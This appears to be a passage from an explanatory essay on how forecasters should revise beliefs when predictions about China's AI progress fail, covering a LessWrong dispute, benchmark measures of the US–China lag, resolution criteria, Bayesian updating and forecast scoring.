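# How to update when forecasts about a rival's AI progress fail: agreeing in advance on what would count as falsification

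## The dispute over Chinese AI and the question it raised

Forecasts about a rival's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) bear on export rules, research budgets and calls to slow development down. When the rival does better than expected, forecasters have reason to change their minds, and critics can fairly ask whether they did. Philosophy of science and probability theory both address how much one failed forecast should change a belief. In practice, people who disagree can also write down beforehand which observations would count against each side, but hardly anyone in the dispute over Chinese AI did so.

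The dispute over Chinese AI became prominent after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a late-2026 podcast text from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recalls that a company most people had never heard of rivalled the best American systems, and that suddenly everyone was saying China had caught up. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reopened the question in July 2026.

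### The thread on LessWrong

In 2025 a user of LessWrong, an online forum whose members discuss reasoning and the risks of AI, published a post titled *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*. *Towards an understanding of the Chinese AI scene*, a later post on the same forum, credits it to the user thedudeabides. He had collected statements about China from writers the forum's members knew well, most of which he listed as bad predictions. He thought the writers had consistently underestimated both China's technical ability and the priority its government gave to AI. The silence afterwards troubled him more than the errors did, and he asked where the post-mortems were.

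Two of the people he had quoted replied. Connor Leahy, an AI-safety advocate, wrote that his remark came from a two-year-old podcast and described the situation at the time, when only American companies were driving a race. He compared the criticism to faulting someone in 2008 for saying in 2006 that there was no recession.

The journalist Garrison Lovely gave the fuller defence. Reuters had reported a claim by one member of a US commission that China was racing towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that surpasses people at essentially all cognitive work). Lovely had written that the commission's 793-page report contained no evidence for this claim, and had said explicitly that he was not asserting the opposite.

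Lovely had also publicised a comment by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, which Larks (2024) reposted almost in full in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Gwern thought Chinese science was strong at following up other people's work but weak at daring leaps, and saw no appetite in China for an AI arms race. Lovely thought V3 and R1 did not clearly refute the claim about science, because they had not advanced the frontier (the most capable AI models at a given date), though they had perhaps made a given capability cheaper. He conceded that the claim about an arms race held up less well, and he believed that DeepSeek had made the Chinese Communist Party more interested in AGI. His critic did not acknowledge this modest update.

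Lovely's critic asked which criteria would falsify Lovely's statements and Gwern's. "What line can we agree on today", he wrote, so that the two of them would not still be fighting over terminology later? After a reminder, Lovely proposed that a government would count as racing toward AGI if it took some dramatic step, such as consolidating large amounts of compute (the computing power that AI needs) into nationalised or government-contracted projects. His example came from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, China puts a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, almost half of the country's AI compute serves a collective under one leading company, and over 80% of new chips go to the site. Lovely asked whether his critic wanted to suggest other thresholds or modifications.

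He did not suggest a criterion. He answered that too much depended on the word "racing", that a race did not require dramatic central investment, and that China had obviously caught up, whatever one called its behaviour. The exchange ended there, without a criterion.

### Why no criterion came out of it

Lovely's offer was almost a usable test, and an hour of negotiation could have fixed its flaws. He named a quantity, the share of compute in state-directed projects, for which the scenario supplied figures, but he gave no date and no source that would measure the share. His threshold was also very high. A China that poured subsidies into five competing companies would not have met it, and neither would the United States, which by Lovely's own account was not racing either, although some American companies were.

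The counter-claim, that China had caught up, was vaguer. It didn't specify which tests counted or how close China had to be to the best American system. Two people could look at identical scores and reach opposite verdicts if one took "caught up" to mean "equal to the frontier" and the other took it to mean "a few months behind and keeping pace". Early on, one commenter complained of not knowing what specifically the forum had got wrong, or what its members should now believe instead. Someone replied with a sigh and a single line from the list.

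The two men were also talking about different things. Lovely's threshold concerned what a government is trying to do, and his critic answered with how good Chinese AI models are. The critic made the same mistake elsewhere in the thread, when a commenter asked for moderately strong evidence that Chinese companies or the Party were trying to build AGI, rather than just trying to build useful AI and keep up with the West. The critic replied that their models were open source and on a par with those of two leading American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter rightly pointed out that this was consistent with the more modest aim. Leaders can preside over excellent chatbots without believing in AGI, and they can also want AGI badly and fail to build it.

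An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, had separated intent from capability in an essay about the situation in early 2025. The essay is a debate between a Believer, who holds that China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer cites DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who says outright that AGI is the goal, and a Bank of China programme worth 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years. The Skeptic replies that this is $28 billion a year, compared with an intended $100 billion a year for the American Stargate project, and that the Chinese money also has to cover robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing. The vocabulary is also open to dispute, because the Chinese term that the Politburo used for AGI in 2023 can also mean "general-purpose AI", and an article in the party newspaper a couple of months later took it in that sense.

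The contributor judged that the Skeptic won the debate, most clearly on government policy, but added that "China" is too broad a subject for the question because founders dream of AGI while officials want practical results. The contributor would change the verdict if the government or major investors radically centralised resources while their public tone changed. Lovely drew a similar line. People who know they are arguing about intent may be closer to agreeing on a test than the thread suggests.

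In the thread, the argument shifted to people's character. The critic called one reply "cope". When Leahy stopped answering, he announced that there had been no update and rested his case. Readers voted him down to −17, which he took as proof that the community lacked humility. But readers downvote rudeness whether or not they have changed their minds about China, so the votes were almost no evidence either way. Some of his opponents behaved no better. One began by wondering why he cared, given that this was his first post and his profile was blank. By then, he said, the narrow question about China mattered less to him than whether the forum could update at all. His doubt that it could was also a claim about the world, but he never said what would count against it, and Lovely's concession evidently did not.

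A version of the unanswered question came up in Washington the following year, with more at stake. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people there how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the proposed policies implied that a larger lead was always better. If no lead is ever large enough, measuring the lead cannot settle whether to slow down. Evaluations had put Chinese systems behind American ones all year, while commentators kept saying that China was closing the gap.

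### Chips, weights and copying

Both sides of the dispute refer to training compute and export controls. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to make an AI model, and more of it generally produces a more capable model. It requires specialised chips, and the most sought-after come from the American company Nvidia. Export controls are the US government's restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American policy came to centre on chips as a chokepoint to keep China from reaching AGI first.

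An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download the model and run or adapt it. Most Chinese companies release their best models this way, and people in the dispute usually call the practice "open source". Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a follower acquire some of the leader's ability cheaply. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a trade-press article from November 2026, reports a widespread belief that Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distillation, which several of the leading ones deny.

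Whether China has "caught up" depends on whether the phrase means staying close behind or being able to take the lead. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI compute, but the best Chinese AI models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation could stretch the gap to nine months. A company that keeps pace partly by copying might stay close behind for years and still be unable to take the lead.

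### Forecasts and the beliefs behind them

A forecast is a statement, made before an event, about what people will observe. It may or may not include a probability. The forecaster derives it from a model, which here means a set of beliefs about how things work. (Engineers also call their systems models, so this report calls those "AI models.") A model is seldom enough to produce a forecast without auxiliary assumptions, which are further beliefs that connect the general picture to the particular observation.

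In the ChinaTalk debate, the Skeptic argues that if people in China expected AGI soon, somebody there would gather 100,000 chips into one cluster, as American companies do, and that nobody has. This argument relies on the auxiliary assumption that they could get the chips. The Believer denies this and blames export controls. The Skeptic answers that China added an estimated one million or more new AI chips in 2024 alone, enough for several such clusters, but spread them thinly over many small sites. The dispute has moved from what Chinese leaders and investors privately believe to how many chips China has and where they are, which outsiders can at least estimate.

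Lovely and his critic lacked a resolution criterion, a written rule for which observation, from which source and by which date, settles a forecast. For Lovely's sense of "racing", the criterion might have been: "The claim holds if, by 31 December 2027, a research institute that we have both named reports that more than half of China's AI compute serves projects under state control." The date and the share are illustrative. Either man could have objected to them, and his objection would have revealed something about what he really believed.

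### What a single observation can refute

The idea that one observation can refute a theory owes much of its prestige to the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he pointed to an asymmetry between refuting and confirming. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. Suppose a claim H implies an observation O. If O fails to appear, H is false. If O does appear, H may still be false, because some other claim may also imply O. Popper concluded that a scientific claim must rule out some possible observations, and in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he added that people must set the criteria for refutation beforehand.

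A single event can refute some claims about a rival. For example, one such release would refute the illustrative claim "No Chinese company will release an AI model that tops this ranking before 2028." But if the forecaster derived that claim from a forecasting model and an assumption about chips, the release would show only that at least one of the two is false, not which one.

The asymmetry does not apply to claims with probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a Chinese company will match the frontier within a year, and one does, that does not refute the forecast, because the forecaster never ruled it out. A longer record does not strictly contradict a probability either, since a fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row. To address this, Popper proposed that scientists treat extremely improbable outcomes as if the theory forbade them. This works well enough in physics,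 where experimenters can repeat a measurement until chance is a negligible explanation, but it helps little with a single event that was given a 10% chance.

Comparing the forecast with a rival one does help. If the first forecaster gave the event 10% and a second gave it 60%, its occurrence favors the second view by a factor of six, without proving either (all these figures are illustrative). Falsification therefore needs a wider definition than Popper's swan suggests. An observation falsifies a claim if the claim ruled it out or, when the claim gives probabilities, if the claim made it much less likely than a competing claim did. Much of what thedudeabides collected neither ruled anything out nor gave a probability, which partly explains how he could think it plainly refuted while the people he quoted thought it unaffected.

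Someone who wants to settle a dispute of this kind first has to turn the claim about the rival into one that can be tested, and then work out how far one failed forecast should change a belief. The next steps are to find out whether the model behind the forecast or an accompanying assumption failed, and to explain why both camps so often count the same event as support. Old forecasts need separate treatment because nobody fixed a criterion while the outcome was open. For new ones, opponents can write down their agreement before anyone knows the result, and they can learn from others who agreed on a test. What a failed forecast about a rival does and does not show depends on all of these steps.

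## Turning a claim about a rival into something that can be checked

The claim that China has caught up still lacks a resolution criterion. A complete criterion specifies the quantity, the instrument used to measure it, a threshold, a date, and the source whose reading is final. It also covers how to handle edge cases and changes to the instrument. In 2026, the choice of instrument alone was enough to reverse the conclusion about whether China had caught up.

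### One claim at a time

A forecaster can go wrong even earlier, by attaching one number to several claims. A forum post on how much China matters for transformative AI (AI that changes society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did) gave a probability for each of its conclusions. One conclusion, put at 65%, was that China could still be important in second or third place, that second place might mean being only a year or two behind, and that the gap would probably widen as the technology matured. A commenter replied that these were three claims and asked which of them the 65% belonged to. The author explained that it was a guess about all three together, and then gave them separate probabilities of 90%, 90% and 80%.

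If the claims are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, so the original guess of 65% was almost exactly right. If they are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. It is 60% if no two of the claims ever fail together (1 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.2), and 80% if the first two fail only when the third does. But a reader who saw only the 65% could not have known that the author gave 80% to a widening gap, the one claim that later measurements can test. The other two claims are worded with "could" and "might", so almost nothing that happens will contradict them.

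The same post gave a 70% probability that the United States was "much more likely" than China to create such AI first, especially within 5 to 15 years. This is a probability about a probability. The commenter suggested instead estimating the chance that the United States creates it first, and the chance that it does so if the technology arrives within that period.

"China has caught up" could also mean several things, which need to be separated. The easiest to turn into a criterion is that the best Chinese AI model is now about as good as the best American one.

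### The quantity and the instrument

The quantity could be the difference in scores on a given day, or the lag between the frontier first reaching a score and the rival reaching it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is a measurement of how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. In July 2026, scaling01's trend lines put the backward-looking gap at six months and the forward-looking gap at eleven, counted from the launch of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to the first Chinese AI model of equal strength.

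The instrument used to measure the gap matters even more. In April 2026 Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report, described the performance gap between the best American and Chinese AI models as "effectively closed", a phrase that China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated in October. On 1 May CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek's new V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, a result The Decoder reported under the headline *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Little had changed in the two or three weeks between the Stanford and CAISI reports, but they had used different instruments.

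Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. A statistical procedure turns the votes into ratings similar to those of chess players. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese entry, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 2.7% of the lower rating. The machine-written digest attached to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a gap of 0.4% between DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 in February 2025, a figure to treat with some care. Arena's ratings measure which answers visitors prefer, so they reflect only differences that visitors are able to judge.

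CAISI's staff give AI models tasks that each model either solves or fails. They adapt item response theory, a technique from psychological testing, and treat AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each AI model i has a capability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that i solves j is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and σ(0) = ½, so a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. The staff choose the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures. They give equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

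On CAISI's published scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance. The lag is based on a comparison with GPT-5, which performed about as well as V4 Pro and which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier.

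DeepSeek's own technical report showed V4 Pro roughly level with American AI models that were only two months old. CAISI, which used different benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), put the lag at eight months. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, which taken alone would suggest near-parity. But V4 Pro scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private benchmark in which an AI model rewrites software in another programming language, and 32% against 71% on a set of hacking challenges. CAISI's figure is the better evidence about general ability, because CAISI committed to its full set of benchmarks in advance and included tasks that DeepSeek could not have seen. However, eight months is an average over five fields, and the lag in a single field can be quite different. In cybersecurity alone, CAISI later found GLM-5.2,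 from the Chinese company Z.ai, similar to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also uses item response theory for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. As scaling01 explains, Epoch estimates the capability at which an AI model would score 50% on each benchmark, and a slope, which is how sharply scores change with capability. This lets Epoch compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. GPT-5 is at exactly 150 on the scale.

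Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, sets the weights in its index by hand and gives 58% of the weight to agent tasks (which require many steps of independent action) and short coding problems. The AI model Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's, according to scaling01's estimates.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial-news company, publishes the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and China Daily both report the figure, but neither explains what it is a percentage of. ChinaTechNews mentions that two Chinese AI models entered the ranking of LiveBench, a public benchmark, but does not connect the gap to that ranking. Two people could settle a bet by looking up Bloomberg's next figure, but they would not know exactly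 what it measured.

| Instrument | Unit | Earlier reading | Reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, in Stanford's AI Index | per cent of the lower rating | 0.4 (February 2025) | 2.7 (March) |
| CAISI's aggregate score | months | none in months | about 8 (V4 Pro, April) |
| ECI, Chinese against American AI models | months | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 (2023 to December 2025) | no comparable average |
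| ECI, open-weight against closed AI models | months | 3 on average (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 on average (January to May) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | per cent, of an unstated quantity | 10 to 15 on average (the year before June 2026) | 9 (May), 6 (June), about 3 (reported in October) |

### Why a small percentage can be a long lag

The percentage gap between two ratings depends on where the scale has its zero, and for ratings like Arena's the zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predicted votes unchanged but shrink the gap between the two leaders from 2.7% to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points would increase it to 8.4%. The 39-point gap is meaningful, however, because on the chess scale that such ratings follow, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten. A 39-point lead therefore means that voters would prefer Opus 4.6 about 56% of the time.

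A gap in points can be converted into months by dividing it by the monthly rise in the top rating. Caixin's digest puts R1 at 1,400 in February 2025, which places o1 near 1,406. The top rating then rose by about 97 points in 13 months, or 7.5 a month. At that rate, 39 points take about five months. This rough estimate rests on two readings and assumes that o1 was the leader in February 2025 and that Arena did not rescale its ratings in between. Still, it suggests that "effectively closed" and "about five months behind" can describe the same two scores. If the digest's figure of 0.4% for the earlier gap is right, the gap on Arena also widened over those 13 months.

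The Next Web compares the 2.7% with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 and writes that the gap has collapsed. At least part of that collapse comes from a change of unit, because the older figures are differences in benchmark results and the newer one is a fraction of a rating. Benchmarks with a maximum score also distort the gap, because once the leading models get close to 100%, as they do on CAISI's mathematics problems, they have little room to extend their lead.

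### Why eight points became four months

Epoch AI reports that between 1 January and 28 May 2026 the best open-weight AI models were on average 8 ECI points below the frontier and lagged it by four months. On another page, it reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate the frontier takes almost seven months to rise 8 points, so the lag could be given as four months or almost seven, and neither figure would be a mistake.

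Most of the difference comes from a rule about ties. For every day of the period, Epoch's analysts take the best open-weight AI model available and find the most recent day on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recompute the whole index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open-weight model beats a former leader in at least 5% of these recomputations, they count it as having caught up. This rule favors the open-weight model. When they require a strictly higher score instead, the lag becomes six months.

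The length of a lag also depends on when the count starts. Suppose an American AI model takes the lead with 150 points on 1 August and keeps it until 1 December, and a Chinese model reaches 150 on 1 March (the dates are illustrative). The lag is seven months if counted from the day the frontier first reached 150, but three if counted from the last day 150 was enough to lead, which is the method Epoch's analysts use. Progress in jumps adds to the confusion. Epoch likens the 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

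When Epoch's analysts compared Chinese with American AI models, they used a simpler rule and treated scores within one point of each other as equal. That seven-month average and the four-month one are based on different groups, periods and rules for ties, so the difference between them doesn't show that China has nearly halved its lag. Epoch itself compares open-weight lags, whose average rose from three months to four.

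### Threshold, date and source

Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind, roughly one generation of AI models. Whether to set a threshold that counts this as catching up depends on why the lag matters. According to scaling01, the length of software task that the best AI models can complete doubles about every four months. If so, a follower eight months behind can handle tasks a quarter as long as the leader can. That difference may matter little to a company that wants a cheap chatbot but a great deal to a government worried about automated hacking.

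A good threshold also lies outside the noise. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, with an uncertainty range from 148.4 to 159.3, so sampling error would mostly decide a bet on whether such a model will reach 152.

The claim needs an exact date because a few days can change the result. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, the highest score in Epoch's table was 157.7, about 6 points above Kimi's. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost 8 points. Lags measured in months can also change suddenly. Epoch's maximum lag of 14 months comes from May 2024, when a Chinese AI model finally passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The lag had grown by a day every day until the new release cut it. Averaging over a quarter avoids most of these jumps. The wording should also show whether the claim has to hold on the date itself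 or at some time before it, which is easier to satisfy.

The two sides also have to accept the source. CAISI is part of NIST, the standards institute within the Department of Commerce. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, NIST's announcement of an earlier evaluation, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Someone who believes that China has caught up might reasonably reject CAISI as a referee, just as the other side might reject China Daily, which the Chinese state owns. Epoch publishes its scores for anyone to check, but it relies on public benchmarks, and it says that open-weight AI models tend to do worse on private ones. CAISI's private tests are harder to train for but also harder for outsiders to inspect. If the two sides can't agree on one source, they can require the results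 from CAISI and Epoch to support the same conclusion.

### Edge cases and changing instruments

The hardest edge case is an AI model that exists but that the public cannot use. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company launched it on 7 April through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 followed on 9 June and scored 160 on Epoch's index. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161. The date on which the frontier reached 160 therefore moves by three and a half months, depending on whether a model counts before the public can use it.

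scaling01 settled on 7 April, because the version that employees used in February may have been a different one and because nobody knows when other AI models became available inside their companies. For a criterion this is the right kind of reason. The completion date says more about who holds the advantage, but outsiders seldom learn it, and a rule that depends on it may never resolve. The cost is a bias. If American companies hold finished AI models back for longer than Chinese ones do, release dates make the lag look shorter than it is.

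A model's nationality can also be unclear. Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have used American AI models commercially, and if one of these subsidiaries trained its own model, the parties might disagree on whether that model was Chinese. The same question arises when a Chinese company builds a model on the weights of an American one.

The measure itself can also change. Epoch's analysts refit the whole index as results come in, so old scores change. In their table from the end of 2025, OpenAI's o3 has 146.8 points and DeepSeek's V3.2 has 144.6, and they noted that no Chinese AI model had yet passed o3. In the May 2026 table, o3 has 147.3 and V3.2 has 146.5. The gap has fallen from 2.2 points to 0.8, so under the rule that scores within one point are equal, V3.2 had matched o3 on its release date, 1 December 2025. A bet on whether a Chinese AI model would match o3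 by the end of 2025 would have resolved "no" using the first table and "yes" using the second.

CAISI changed its unit of measurement. In September 2025, it reported that the best American AI model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. Its December evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking listed separate benchmark results and gave no overall lag. Its evaluation of V4 Pro gave the gap in months. Someone who had tied a forecast to the 2025 format would have had to calculate the number themselves.

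With every part filled in, the claim might read: "China has caught up if, on average over the second quarter of 2027, the best publicly available AI model from a company headquartered in mainland China is no more than two months behind the frontier, counted from the day the frontier first reached that model's score. The scores are the point estimates that Epoch shows on 15 July 2027. Later revisions and unreleased AI models do not count. If Epoch has stopped publishing its index, CAISI's aggregate score is used instead, and if that is also unavailable, the question is void." The figures and dates are illustrative.

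### Two forecasts from Sentinel

Sentinel, a team of forecasters that watches for large-scale risks, published a forecast giving a 73% chance, with a range from 65% to 80%, that there would be a Chinese "Fable-level" AI model by March 2027. It defined "Fable-level" as an ECI score of 160 or more. The forecast specifies the quantity, instrument, threshold and source, but not whether the period ends on the first or last day of March, or whether a later revision of the score counts.

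A reader recalled that in April 2026 Sentinel's forecasters had expected an open-source AI model with "Mythos-level" capabilities on 15 December 2026 on average, with a 90% range from 17 May 2026 to 29 May 2028. The reader asked whether they had set a lower bar in April or had since moved their estimate back. The reply was that the two forecasts seemed pretty consistent, since Mythos and Fable were at a similar level. On a second reading, the reader noticed that the April forecast gave a central date, by which the chance is about 50%, while the newer one gave the chance by a later date, which should be higher.

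A rough calculation supports this. If the April forecast has a median of 15 December and follows a lognormal curve (one with a long tail of late dates) fitted to that median and the upper end of the range, it implies a chance of about 65% by 1 March 2027 and 70% by 31 March. Sentinel stated neither assumption. The later forecast of 73% is slightly more optimistic, if it differs at all. But the two forecasts answer different questions, because an American company could release the open-source AI model and a Chinese company could keep its weights closed. The only reason to treat the thresholds as equal is that outside estimates of Mythos's score on Epoch's index are close to Fable's score.

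The March 2027 deadline is still ahead. Kimi K2.6 was the best Chinese AI model in Epoch's May 2026 table, with 151.6 points, and scaling01's preliminary figure for Kimi K3 was also below 160. Chinese companies would need to gain 8.4 points between late April 2026 and 1 March 2027 to reach 160. That is just under 10 points a year, and the frontier has been rising by 14 a year. One Sentinel respondent thought the trend would reach 160 if it continued, but that a chip shortage could stop it. scaling01's trend line for Chinese AI models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, with a 90% band from late December to mid-June.

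The trend is so close to the mark that the missing details could decide the result. V3.2's score differs by almost two points between Epoch's two tables, which is about seven weeks of progress at the frontier's pace. The April forecast is even harder to check because it gives no number for "Mythos-level". If an open-weight AI model reaches 160 in spring 2027 but does poorly at hacking, Sentinel's forecasters will have to decide afterwards whether it counts.

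## How far one missed forecast should move a belief

Sentinel's forecasters gave a 73% chance that a Chinese AI model would score 160 on Epoch's index by March 2027, which anyone will be able to check. If none does, critics may tell the forecasters to change their minds about China. How much they should change their minds depends on the probability that people with a different view gave to the same outcome.

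### Bayes' rule with odds

Take two views of Chinese AI. On view A, Chinese companies follow closely but cannot lead, and there is a 10% chance that one of them will top Epoch's index within a year. On view B they are about to overtake, and the chance is 40%. A reader starts out 80% sure of A and gives B the other 20%. (These figures, and all others for views A and B below, are illustrative.)

In odds, the reader starts at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1 for A. Bayes' rule, the theorem that tells people how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use in this form:

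odds afterwards = odds before × P(observation if A is true) / P(observation if B is true)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If a Chinese AI model takes the lead, the ratio is 0.10/0.40, which is 4 to 1 against A. The odds in favor of A, which started at 4 to 1, fall to even, a probability of 50%. If the year passes without a Chinese lead, the ratio is 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, and the odds rise to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

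The surprise moves the reader's belief by 30 points, while the quiet year moves it by 6. People on both sides thought a quiet year more likely than not, so seeing one does little to show which side is right.

| Belief in A before | After a Chinese lead | After a year without one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% | 86% |
| 99% | 96% | 99.3% |

Someone who was 99% sure of A should still be 96% sure after the surprise. Their doubt has grown almost fourfold, though to a critic they seem to be refusing to learn. The critic can fairly ask why they were 99% sure in the first place, but can't fairly demand that they give up A because of one event.

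The competing view matters just as much. Had believers in B given the event only 12%, the ratio would have been 1.2 to 1, and the reader would have gone from 80% to 77%. The forecast from view A would have failed just as badly, with very little consequence. (Whether the loss of confidence should fall on the model behind the forecast or on an auxiliary assumption is a separate problem.)

Before the year begins, the reader can also work out how likely each move is. The chance of a Chinese lead is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 16%, so the belief has a 16% chance of dropping 30 points and an 84% chance of rising 5.7. Multiplying each change by its chance gives about 4.8 points in both directions, for an expected change of zero. This is true whatever the numbers, because the average of a person's possible later beliefs, weighted by their chances, has to equal the present belief, so someone who expects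 next year's releases to make them more worried about China should be more worried today.

Upward and downward moves in confidence need not be equally common. The reader will probably finish the year slightly surer of A, and could do so several years in a row without any fault in their reasoning, as long as a surprise would have lowered their confidence a lot.

### How many forecasts it takes

One surprise left the reader at 50%, which settles nothing. Suppose someone starts at even odds and wants 20 to 1 before calling the matter closed. Likelihood ratios from independent questions multiply, so their logarithms add, and the natural way to measure progress is the average logarithm that one question contributes. If B is right, the event happens 40% of the time, and each question adds on average

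0.4 × ln(0.40/0.10) + 0.6 × ln(0.60/0.90) ≈ 0.31

in favour of B. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so it takes about ten questions. If A is right, the average is

0.9 × ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.40) ≈ 0.23

in favour of A, and it takes about thirteen. A needs more because the evidence for it consists mainly of things that did not happen. The reader who starts at 80% for A would need about fourteen questions to end at 20 to 1 for B, but only about seven to end there for A.

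These are averages, and the results for any particular set of questions will vary by chance. Starting from even odds, seeing exactly four events out of ten makes the odds 22 to 1 for B. Seeing three makes them less than 4 to 1 for B, and seeing two makes them favour A. If B is right, the chance of seeing two or fewer is about 17%, so even ten good questions will mislead people about that often.

### Questions about one rival overlap

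Forecasting questions about China's AI progress are rarely independent. Suppose five questions each ask whether a Chinese AI model will lead a different ranking, and each has a 10% chance of a yes if view A is right and a 40% chance if view B is right. One strong release then tops all five rankings. Multiplying the five likelihood ratios gives 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1 in favor of B. But if the rankings always move together, the five results count as only one piece of evidence, and the correct ratio is 4 to 1.

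Most sets of questions lie somewhere in between. A rule of thumb from survey statistics is to divide the number of questions, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between them. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.3 (an illustrative figure) count as about 2.7 independent ones. Chips are an obvious common cause. If China has many more chips than outsiders thought, forecasts about its training runs, benchmark scores and lag may fail together.

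Forecasts can also fail together because one person based them all on the same assumption. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and several of his numbers were too low. Treating each of those misses as a separate refutation would count the same wrong guess several times.

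### Scoring a record

Researchers use scoring rules to compare forecasters over many questions. The best-known is the Brier score, which *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) names as the measure used in forecasting tournaments.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a Chinese AI model takes the lead, a 10% forecast scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and a 40% forecast scores 0.36. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* reports scores of 0.146 for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters (the small minority of participants who earned that title by their accuracy) and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters.

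The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. If China leads, the 10% forecast scores ln 0.10 = −2.30 and the 40% forecast scores −0.92. The difference, 1.39, is the logarithm of 4, the same likelihood ratio as before. Adding up logarithmic scores is therefore equivalent to applying Bayes' rule.

Under both rules, forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 40% chance expects a Brier score of 0.24 for saying 40% and a worse score, 0.33, for saying 10%.

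Forecasters of similar skill are hard to tell apart by either rule. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues built a set of 1,417 questions for AI forecasters in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, enough to detect a Brier score difference of 0.004. With smaller sets, it often remains unclear which forecaster is better. Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question on the site's own scale, but if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had a statistically significant lead of 20 points.

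### Misses without the hits

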